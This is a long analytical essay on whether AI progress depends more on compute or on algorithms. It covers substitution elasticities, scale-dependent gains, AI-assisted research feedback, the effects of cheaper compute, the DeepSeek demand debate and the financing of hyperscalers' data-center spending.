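| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The last four rows are hard to tell apart at ten times the labor, so early experience with AI researchers will provide little evidence of where the ceiling is.

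In the Cobb-Douglas form of the same function, a developer with a fifth of the compute makes algorithmic progress √5, or about 2.2, times more slowly. With ρ = −0.2, the slowdown is a factor of 2.4 with today's labor, 3.8 with 1,000 times as much labor, and five near the ceiling. If thinking is a poor substitute for testing, chips matter more as AI researchers become plentiful.

Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's speed. One estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to −0.4. Forethought gives several reasons to expect AI research to be less constrained than a factory. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, so applying them to a millionfold increase is a very long extrapolation. They are based on adding workers, whereas AIs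 doing research could also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight people who research AI, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. Over longer periods, firms also reorganize production around whatever is abundant, and the measured value of ρ moves toward 0.

Forethought also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Skeptics answer that the important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so they grow along with those runs. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though the world can now run far fewer experiments of that relative size than it could ten years ago, because the largest runs have grown faster than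 the total supply of compute. This is a good reply as long as the measured progress came from new ideas.

Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and it gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, still gives about a 15% chance to software progress on that scale. The two sides mostly agree that such rapid growth is possible but unlikely, so their views are closer than their arguments suggest.

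Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research itself. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer one from changes in the relative prices of labor and compute, but their result was inconclusive. Wu and eight co-authors, led by Tom Cunningham of METR, suggest that a developer could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

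### Gains that appear only at large scale

The faster estimates put software progress at tenfold a year. At that rate, the software behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as that behind OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho points out that the two designs aren't different enough to make that easy to believe.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the algorithmic gains by replacing recent improvements in a small modern language model with older versions. Most of the replacements made little difference. Undoing four improvements together raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33, although multiplying their separate effects predicted a factor of 3.43. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, they could account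 for a gain of less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' work implied for 2012 to 2023.

Much of the rest depended on scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, dates from 2017 and replaced an older design called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarizes a comparison in which, for equal performance, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP and about 28 times as much at 10¹⁷. The transformer's design was the same in both cases, but its advantage was greater in the larger training run.

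The other big change, known as Chinchilla rebalancing, was to spend a given compute budget on a smaller model and more training text. In Gundlach and colleagues' original analysis, these two changes account for 91% of total efficiency gains at the 2025 frontier, which they set at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. In their revised analysis, which uses the 2023 level of compute, the total gain is smaller, about 3,360-fold, and the two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The 2024 study had credited the transformer with only about 20% of the gains from algorithms.

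If this is right, a world with less compute would also have slower software progress. According to Forethought's account of the results, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling roughly every 7 months. If every training run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of that gain came from the switch to transformers, so progress at a fixed scale has been even slower since then.

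Less compute could also make good methods harder to discover. An invention that yields a hundredfold gain in a huge run may seem to help only slightly in a small one. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has also described many ideas that work at small scale and fail at large scale. This dependence on scale weakens Forethought's reply about large experiments. If much of the measured progress came from running old inventions at greater scale, its steadiness doesn't show that researchers can manage without large experiments.

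The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use only part of the model for each word. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it is twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size, so the yearly gain over them is zero. A forecaster who applies a historical figure of threefold a year to a future with no growth in compute could overestimate future gains.

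A serious weakness of the evidence is that the experiments were tiny. They used about 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and stayed below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the results for frontier models are extrapolated across at least five orders of magnitude. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began large-scale training of reasoning models. Forethought thinks this training probably depends on scale too, but nobody has measured it properly.

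Better data is the main alternative explanation. Beren Millidge argues in *most algorithmic progress is data progress* that what forecasters call algorithmic progress is mostly better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, so the two gains overlap.

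Better training data helps explain why models improved so much in 2025 while training compute grew little. Algorithms whose benefits depend on scale can't easily explain this. The importance of data also supports the software view, because AI systems could test many data sets without much human judgment. But Patel and Han's experiments were also small, and they suspect that large models benefit less from careful data selection. Most of their data sets were filtered versions of the same web crawl, and developers can refine the same text only so many times. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow AI-led progress without stopping it.

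Scale dependence doesn't rule out an explosion either. Larger training runs may reveal methods that nobody could have noticed before. AI researchers who began work after another large increase in compute might then find more than the historical rate suggests. In that case, the build-out would matter a great deal until the explosion began, and much less afterward.

### How strong the feedback is in 2026

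Wu, Cunningham and their co-authors tried to calculate how close AI is to sustaining its own acceleration. They asked whether a better model raises research productivity enough to produce another improvement of the same size, with no growth in human staff or training compute. For that to happen, the product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return to research effort, the research effort gained from each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the ECI points gained from better algorithms.

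The calculation assumes a return of 1 on research effort because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. This means that 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. In past models, such a gain added roughly one ECI point. The feedback loop between AI capability and research therefore sustains itself if each added point makes research about 15% more productive.

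They estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. The co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and even a twofold gain works out to only about 4% per point.

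The 15% threshold is only as reliable as the estimates of algorithmic progress behind it. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research inputs grow no faster than assumed, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%. Anthropic's fourfold figure would then clear it, but the METR survey's figures would not. Scale-dependent gains raise the threshold. The paper's appendix describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outrun the available training compute, and capability stalls until someone adds more.

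Developers' own measures show that AI is doing much more of the research than it used to:

- Anthropic reports that its engineers merged roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.
- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

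None of these figures measures research progress. A developer can produce more code without finding better algorithms, and can spend far more on AI labor without getting a proportional return. Marcus objects in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control, while advanced AI will need new ideas. Todd also thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough for a large acceleration.

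AI's uneven abilities could also limit the effect. Suppose two parts of training each use half of the compute, and AI makes one ten times as efficient. Total compute falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if that part needed no compute, the gain would be only twofold until someone improved the other part. Wu, Cunningham and their co-authors therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI speeds up work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, until progress stalls on the remaining work.

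The technologist Ramez Naam is more skeptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In Wu and Cunningham's formula, a gap that large would mean that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 ECI points, which is close to the lower end of METR's survey and far below Anthropic's fourfold figure. Much of the disagreement about the loop is therefore about how much AI helps researchers today, which developers could measure with controlled trials. Naam still expects extremely fast progress by the standards of other technologies, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

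Even a correct estimate of today's loop could quickly go out of date. Wu, Cunningham and their co-authors believe each ECI point is adding more to research productivity than it used to. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics, a field in which models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving famous open problems in 2026. But the post also reports Luis Garicano and Alex Imas's finding that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, which suggests ideas are becoming harder to find.

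The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, and attributed mostly to AI, doesn't establish that AI progress has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows mathematically that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and that a self-amplifying loop can begin before any acceleration is visible. Anthropic's compute and staff were also growing throughout the period. The test would be clearer if a developer's compute and staff stopped growing for a year or so while its AI kept improving. Progress would then keep getting faster if the loop were self-amplifying, and gradually slow if it weren't.

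## Whether much cheaper compute would speed progress

A tenfold fall in the cost of compute would probably bring advanced AI forward by several months to two years, as long as manufacturers could supply the extra computing power. If they couldn't, the date would barely move. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a tenfold fall would equal almost nine years of improvement at that rate.

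Cheaper servers alone wouldn't cut the full cost of compute tenfold. A one-gigawatt site whose servers cost a tenth as much would still need its building, network and electricity, so its annual cost would fall from $8.5 billion to about $3.9 billion. A dollar would then buy only 2.2 times as much compute. If each chip instead did ten times as much work for the same price and power, the site would produce ten times as much compute for the same annual cost. The examples below assume that the full cost of compute falls tenfold.

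### If budgets stay the same

Suppose a developer's training compute normally grows fivefold a year, close to the recent growth in Anthropic's total compute. The price of compute then falls tenfold, and the developer keeps its budget the same and runs ten times as much training as it had planned. Without the price fall, reaching that amount would have taken another log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years. Compute then goes on growing fivefold a year from the higher level, so the developer stays 1.4 years ahead of its old path. If compute were growing only 2.7-fold a year, the same price fall would put the developer 2.3 years ahead.

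Algorithms also improve while a developer waits for more compute, so a tenfold gain in compute may be worth less than the 1.4 years it would take to arrive at fivefold annual growth. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year regardless of compute, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the tenfold gain is worth about 10 months. If they become ten times as efficient, it is worth 7 months. On the compute view, the gain is worth the full 1.4 years, because the extra chips also run experiments that eventually improve the algorithms.

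The equation from Whitfill and colleagues gives a result inside this range. With ten times as much compute, the time horizon becomes 7.7 times as long, which is almost three doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, that increase would otherwise take about a year.

### If buyers respond to the lower price

Budgets probably wouldn't stay the same. The price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), measures how strongly buyers respond to a price. If it is constant, a fall in price from P₁ to P₂ changes the quantity they buy by this factor:

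Q₂/Q₁ = (P₁/P₂)^ε

Spending is price times quantity, so when the price falls from P₁ to P₂, spending changes by a factor of (P₁/P₂)^(ε−1). It rises if ε is above 1 and falls if ε is below 1. The table applies this to a tenfold fall in price, assuming that training compute normally grows fivefold a year and that a constant share of compute goes to training.

| Elasticity | Compute bought | Total spending | Compute growth gained |
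|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much | 0.7 years |
| 1 (fixed budget) | 10 times | unchanged | 1.4 years |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times | 2.9 years |

An elasticity of 1.5 is only illustrative. With that elasticity, a tenfold fall in the price of compute would raise the five hyperscalers' yearly spending from roughly $800 billion in 2026 to about $2.5 trillion. Electricity use would more than triple even if the new chips used a tenth as much energy per calculation, and would rise 32-fold if they were cheaper but no more efficient.

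Customers would also want more compute if it were cheaper. If serving them halved the share of compute used for training, the gain would shrink from 2.1 years to 1.7.

### If factories can't make more chips

Suppose factories can make a million accelerator chips a year and competition among buyers sets the price at $30,000. A government then offers to pay 90% of every purchase. At the old price, each chip would cost its buyer $3,000, and buyers would want far more than a million. They bid against each other until the price reaches $300,000, at which point each chip again costs its buyer $30,000. Buyers still get a million chips, and the sellers collect the $270 billion subsidy.

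Cheaper loans similarly let developers bid more without adding chips. If only one developer gets cheaper loans, it gains compute and its rivals lose some. That could change when advanced AI arrives, since the developer might use the chips better or worse than its rivals would have, but the effect is much smaller than that of a tenfold increase in compute for everyone.

Supply usually rises a little when prices do. If a 1% higher price increases chip supply by 0.5%, and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, the same 90% subsidy raises the number of chips sold about 2.4-fold and the price sellers receive about 5.6-fold. That increase in chips sold equals roughly half a year of compute growth. High prices also pay for new chip factories, but Epoch AI estimates that such expansion takes four to five years, which is longer than any of the gains in the table.

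A technical advance adds compute even if chip factories never expand. If each chip does ten times as much work, the same number of chips provides ten times as much compute. More efficient software also gets more work out of chips that are already running. Lower profit margins reduce prices, but they add no compute unless manufacturers can build more servers.

### A single fall and a faster trend

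A one-time fall in the price of compute would let developers reach each level of training compute sooner, while a faster yearly decline would make training compute grow faster. If the cost-effectiveness of chips doubled every year instead of growing 1.3-fold, and spending grew as before, training compute would grow about 7.7-fold a year rather than fivefold.

If compute were the only thing that mattered, the faster trend would bring a milestone two years away forward by about five months, and one ten years away forward by about two years. The one-time tenfold fall in price would bring both forward by 1.4 years. The faster trend has a larger effect only for milestones that were originally about seven years away or more. For anyone who expects advanced AI within a few years, sudden falls in price and the amount of compute that already exists therefore matter more than a modest change in how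 fast chips improve.

If the price of compute fell faster, new chips would make old ones obsolete sooner, and replacing the old ones would use up some of the benefit.

### What would run short next

A developer that can afford ten times as many chips can run more experiments at once, but the chips aren't necessarily faster. Each training step depends on the one before, so an experiment that takes six weeks may still take most of that time. Someone also has to choose the experiments and interpret the results. In the Cobb-Douglas form of the previous section's research equation, ten times as much experiment compute speeds up algorithmic progress only about threefold if research labor stays the same.

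Data could limit the larger training runs. Under the usual rule for pre-training, a developer that uses ten times as much compute increases both the size of the model and the amount of training text by a factor of about 3.2 (√10), but good new text has become harder to find. Cheaper compute helps developers use models to write and filter training data, though a model may not learn anything new from the additional data.

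Because of these limits, a tenfold fall in the price of compute would speed progress less than in the simple calculation. Work that needs mostly chips would speed up quickly, but work that needs judgment or long experiments would hold back the rest.

### What AI researchers think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues answered it, though most questions went to only some of them. To gauge how much different inputs had contributed to past progress, AI Impacts asked participants to imagine the past decade with half as much of one input and estimate how much less progress there would have been.

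The five inputs were researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work to make training data sets larger and more available, funding, and progress in algorithms. Participants thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress most. They ranked researcher effort and algorithms lowest. Grace and colleagues charted the means, medians and quartiles of the estimates without printing the numbers, and said that views on every input varied widely.

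The ranking is weaker evidence that cheap compute speeds progress than it looks, because the question reduced some inputs by more than others. Participants imagined that computing costs had fallen only about half as far, on a logarithmic scale, over "the last n years". If costs had really fallen 100-fold, the imagined fall would be tenfold, leaving compute ten times as expensive as it really was. At a 30% yearly improvement, costs fall about 14-fold in a decade, and half of that on a log scale is 3.7-fold. At the end of the decade, a fixed budget would then buy 27% as much compute as it really did, whereas halving funding leaves 50% of the money. Participants may have ranked computing costs first partly because the question took away more of that input.

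Far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, meaning that halving an input would have made no difference or eliminated all progress. Grace and colleagues suspect that some participants misunderstood the question. In 2024 they also wrote that the evenness of the estimates "cuts against a common narrative" in which cheap computing is the main driver of progress. When the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the study in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues left out that remark and put the question in an appendix, but still concluded that participants saw all five inputs as substantial contributors.

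The sample also had relatively few people from industry, where the largest training runs take place. In a check of random samples, industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The question was about the past, and losing half of an earlier price fall could slow progress more than a new fall would speed it up, if data or researchers now limit progress more than compute does.

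AI Impacts published its next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), participants put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. That change doesn't isolate the effect of cheaper compute from that of better algorithms or anything else that happened between the surveys. Frontier companies are publishing less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample, so their researchers are probably still underrepresented.

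### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek provided something close to a natural experiment. Its V3 model roughly matched or outperformed Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute. DeepSeek then built a reasoning model, R1, on V3, and the attention R1 received led many commentators to predict that AI companies would need fewer chips.

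Epoch AI argued the opposite within weeks. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already invoked the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently lowers its effective price so much that people use more of it in total. Epoch AI agreed with his conclusion but distrusted the analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that greater efficiency reduces total energy use. The effect depends on the market. Using water more efficiently, in irrigation and elsewhere, has often raised consumption, while better fuel economy in cars tends to save fuel.

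Epoch AI framed the question in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace other goods with AI when AI gets cheaper. When it is above 1, AI's share of the economy's spending rises as its price falls, and when it is below 1, that share shrinks. For a product that makes up only a small part of the economy, the elasticity of substitution nearly equals the price elasticity in the table above.

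The history of computing gives mixed evidence on whether cheaper computation leads to more spending on it. The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then declined relative to the economy after the dot-com crash, even though computation kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that buyers eventually had most of the computing products they wanted; a second smartphone, for example, adds little for someone who already owns one.

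AI could reach a similar point if it stopped at the level of a good chatbot. Epoch AI thinks it won't, because AI that can replace workers has a much larger market. American wages and other labor income make up about 60% of GDP, while spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% in early 2025. Matching the labor share would take a hundredfold increase, but that increase depends on AI that can do nearly all human work. The larger market is therefore a reason to expect high spending once such AI exists, and it can speed up that AI's arrival only to the extent that investors pay in advance.

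The prediction of lower spending was badly wrong. Hyperscaler capex is on course to nearly double in 2026. That increase is a better test than 2025 spending, much of which developers had already committed to before R1 came out. Investment in American AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, above the 2000 peak for computers, although the two measures cover different things.

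It is harder to estimate how much of the increase came from cheaper AI. If chips become 1.3 times as cost-effective each year and algorithms three times as efficient, the price of effective compute falls 3.9-fold. Capex rose 1.9-fold. If the falling price caused all of that rise, the elasticity would be 1 + log 1.9 / log 3.9, or about 1.5. But spending also rose because models became more useful, revenue grew, and developers feared falling behind. If these other factors alone would have doubled spending, the elasticity is about 1, and it could be lower.

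DeepSeek's result also surprised developers less than it surprised commentators. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold saving equals about two years of the usual trend. Companies that already expected such savings had little reason to cancel data centers. The episode shows that a large gain in efficiency need not reduce demand for chips, a weaker claim than the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases total use.

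### Cheaper old capabilities and costlier new ones

Much of the confusion about DeepSeek came from mixing up the cost of training a model to a given level of performance with the cost of reaching a new level. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how cheaper hardware and better algorithms reduce the first. The second can rise at the same time, because developers use the savings to train larger models.

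If a leading model's final training run costs $100 million, yearly gains of 1.3-fold for chips and threefold for algorithms would let a developer match it three years later for about $1.7 million. But the compute in the largest runs has been growing about 4.2-fold a year. Even with cheaper chips, the cost of the leading run would rise about 3.2-fold a year, reaching about $3.3 billion after three years. GPT-5's smaller run shows that developers don't always follow this trend, but the cost of matching an existing model can fall while the cost of training a new leading model rises.

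The price of using a model of fixed quality has fallen even faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that, at equal benchmark performance, prices for language models' output may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. By another estimate it cites, the expected cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.2-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024 competition questions. These rates vary too widely for any single figure for the price of AI to be much use in a forecast. Prices can also fall without any technical progress, because they include profit margins that can shrink.

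Epoch AI distinguishes the access effect, in which an existing level of performance becomes more widely available, from the performance effect, in which the best models improve. Distillation mostly produces the access effect. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek's changes to the design of V3 to produce both, because they should keep working in much larger training runs. One of them, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts. A developer with more chips than DeepSeek could use the same methods to train a better model instead of a cheaper one.

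The performance effect matters most for when the first advanced AI arrives. The access effect determines how soon others can follow, though it can also speed progress indirectly by giving more researchers good models to work with. The trends that forecasters extrapolate already include steep yearly price cuts for old capabilities, so adding 1.4 years of progress for each tenfold cut would count the same improvement twice. A fall in prices would bring the date forward only if it were larger than expected.

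## Whether the build-out can keep its pace

Spending on AI compute will very probably grow in 2027, since hyperscalers have already signed contracts for much of it. Growth is likely to slow after that, because hyperscalers now spend almost all the cash their businesses bring in, and the leading developers can keep increasing their share of the world's chips for only a few more years. But forecasters have repeatedly underestimated this spending, so any exact date for the slowdown is doubtful.

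### Larger projects take longer

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that compute growth would soon slow, because investors can't know in advance how much a bigger investment will return. If they were sure that a thousand times as much compute would pay for itself, they could order it all at once. Since they aren't, Epoch AI expects them to increase compute about tenfold, sell the resulting models, and decide from the revenue whether to go further. Each round takes at least as long as the lead time, which grows with the size of the order:

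| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

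Every tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects lengthening lead times to delay this until around 2035.

The delay is as long as five years, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, because the delays accumulate. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each 2.2-fold step takes about four months longer than the last. If the first takes a year, the next three take about 16, 20 and 24 months, and the developer needs about 9.3 years to reach $1 trillion instead of 5.3. The result depends heavily on how much time is added per tenfold increase. Epoch AI also mentions adding eight months or even four,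 for which the same calculation gives 2033 or early 2032.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that investors will hold back money for the next data center until the last one has earned something. If they don't wait, a long lead time delays the first data center but doesn't slow growth, because a company that starts a new one every year still finishes one every year. Epoch AI acknowledges that investors might not need to wait if benchmarks became good enough at predicting what a model will earn. Builders can also work faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, though such a project normally takes one to two years.

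### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

A simple model shows where a limit like Epoch AI's nine months per training run could come from. Suppose a developer wants a model by a certain date and has to fix its chips and methods when the run starts. Starting earlier gives it more computing time but commits it to older technology. If chips become 1.3 times as cost-effective each year and algorithms three times as efficient, the technology improves 3.9-fold a year. A run of L years then yields effective compute proportional to:

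L / 3.9^L

This is largest when L = 1/ln 3.9, or about 0.73 years (just under nine months). An 18-month run would use the chips for twice as long as a nine-month run and yield 28% less effective compute.

The limit on the length of a training run depends on how fast progress is. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, the best length would be about 18 months, so a slowdown in algorithms would let developers recover some growth by training for longer. Growing budgets shorten the best length, because a developer that waits can also afford more chips.

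### When budgets stop growing

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) calculates how growth in computing power would slow once spending on a single training system stopped increasing. The system that OpenAI's partners planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, would be about 160 times as powerful as the one used to train GPT-4 in 2022, which works out to 3.55-fold growth a year. Chips accounted for about 1.4-fold growth a year, and the rest came from spending, as the cost of a system rose 2.35-fold a year to $22–28 billion.

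If costs kept rising at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first figure borderline plausible, but thinks nobody will pay the second unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stopped growing, better chips alone would provide growth of 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold would take until about 2050.

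A commenter on the post started from the supply of chips instead. If chip production kept growing 1.3-fold a year and each chip improved 1.2-fold, compute would grow 1.56-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Chip designers might also accept lower profits in a weaker market, but Nesov calculates that this would save less than three years, and only once. The disagreement is over how much growth would slow, but even the milder estimate implies a severe slowdown.

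The dollar figures already look too low. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centers, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites the Financial Times. That is twice what Nesov thought barely plausible for 2028, although it is only a plan and the money needn't all go into one training system. But a higher limit on budgets adds surprisingly little time. With costs rising 2.35-fold a year, a developer that can afford twice as much reaches its limit only ten months later, and one that can afford ten times as much reaches it 2.7 years later.

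### Paying for it

Until recently, hyperscalers could easily pay for data centers out of operating cash flow, the cash their ordinary business brings in. Capital spending by the five largest took a little over a third of that cash from 2018 to 2021 and 45% from 2022 to 2025, according to ICICI Bank Research figures reported by NDTV Profit. ICICI expects the share to reach 90% in 2026 and 104% in 2027.

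In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were together $45.2 billion short after capex, by Finance.ua's account, compared with $36.4 billion left over in the same quarter of 2025. Meta's cash flow after capex was negative for the first time since it went public in 2012, while Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over. S&P Global Ratings expects negative free operating cash flow at all six of the largest spenders, including SpaceX, in both 2026 and 2027 (*AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*, 2026). S&P doesn't project a recovery until 2029, according to IT-Online's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026).

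Companies are borrowing to cover the gap. The rating agency Fitch counts about $277 billion of bonds from the five hyperscalers in 2026, up from $108 billion in 2025, according to the German article *KI-Anleihen*. Lenders are also charging more. A Meta bond issued in November and due in 2056 pays 2.2 percentage points more than US government debt, about 0.9 points more than a comparable Meta bond from April.

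That increase is a minor problem for a company like Meta. If it borrowed the full $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site, an extra 0.9 percentage points would cost about $340 million a year, or 4% of the site's annual cost. Weaker borrowers have a more serious problem. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has a bond with a 9.625% interest rate that investors now value at about 75 cents on the dollar, so new lenders would probably want a much higher rate. The Standard's *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says* reports that many private loans, including to weaker borrowers, fall due between 2027 and 2029. It also cites Moody's warning that chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers increasingly invest in, lend to and buy from one another, so trouble at one could spread to the rest.

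### Promises that don't count as debt

Hyperscalers owe much more than they have borrowed. In mid-2026, Moody's counted about $770 billion of adjusted debt at the five largest, and $2.8 trillion of commitments that this figure mostly leaves out (Key4biz, *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027*). About $1 trillion of the commitments are leases on data centers that the companies haven't yet begun to use, up from $662 billion at the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

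These leases are missing from reported debt because a company generally records a lease as a liability only once the building is available. The Spokesman-Review's *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*, which carries a Reuters count of company filings, cautions against simply adding them to debt. The lease totals are raw sums of payments over many years, while recorded liabilities are discounted to present value. Oracle is the most exposed, with $260 billion of these leases, nearly seven times the lease liabilities on its balance sheet. Its leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, and it has to pay the rent even if its customers don't renew their contracts.

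Commitments on this scale make a sudden stop in 2027 less likely, because a company can't easily get out of a signed lease. They also make a later slowdown more damaging if revenue disappoints. Companies differ in how much more they can borrow. KBRA, another rating agency, counts $3.2 trillion of commitments and guarantees at seven large AI spenders, but finds that six of them have low debt relative to earnings, even with existing leases included. Moody's likewise thinks most hyperscalers can take on more debt. It expects strong demand for AI compute in 2027, but warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually slow spending, especially at the weaker companies.

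### What investors expect

In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers for November 2026, 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. The share had been 30% in October, as Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* reports, and in November 31% named a credit crisis at a hyperscaler as the greatest risk to markets. The 169 respondents manage $461 billion.

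The survey is better evidence of investors' mood than of the number of data centers. Its question was about a cut at any one hyperscaler, which could happen while total spending kept rising. Oracle already expects its capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, but it still plans to add seven gigawatts of capacity over the next few years.

Fund managers also gave this warning a year too early. In November 2025, they told Bank of America that companies were overinvesting, according to Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment*. Hyperscalers then nearly doubled their capex. The new survey deserves somewhat more weight because the companies now depend on lenders, who can refuse to fund them. In 2025, they could mostly pay from their own cash and ignore skeptical shareholders.

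### Forecasts that were too low

Rating agencies have forecast this spending no better than fund managers have. In January 2026, Moody's expected six companies to invest $500 billion that year (Los Angeles Times, *Data centers will need $3 trillion through 2030, Moody's says*, 2026) and $600 billion in 2027 (Capacity, 2026). *Power without delivery*, a later Moody's report, put the 2026 figure at $785 billion. By the end of November, Moody's expected over $800 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027, so it had raised both forecasts by at least 60% in less than a year.

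Companies have underestimated their own spending as well. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft told investors they would spend in 2026. The total was a little over $640 billion in January and $720–745 billion in July. In October the top of the range fell to $740 billion because Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion. It did so because some outside suppliers were delivering computing capacity late, not because it had decided to build less.

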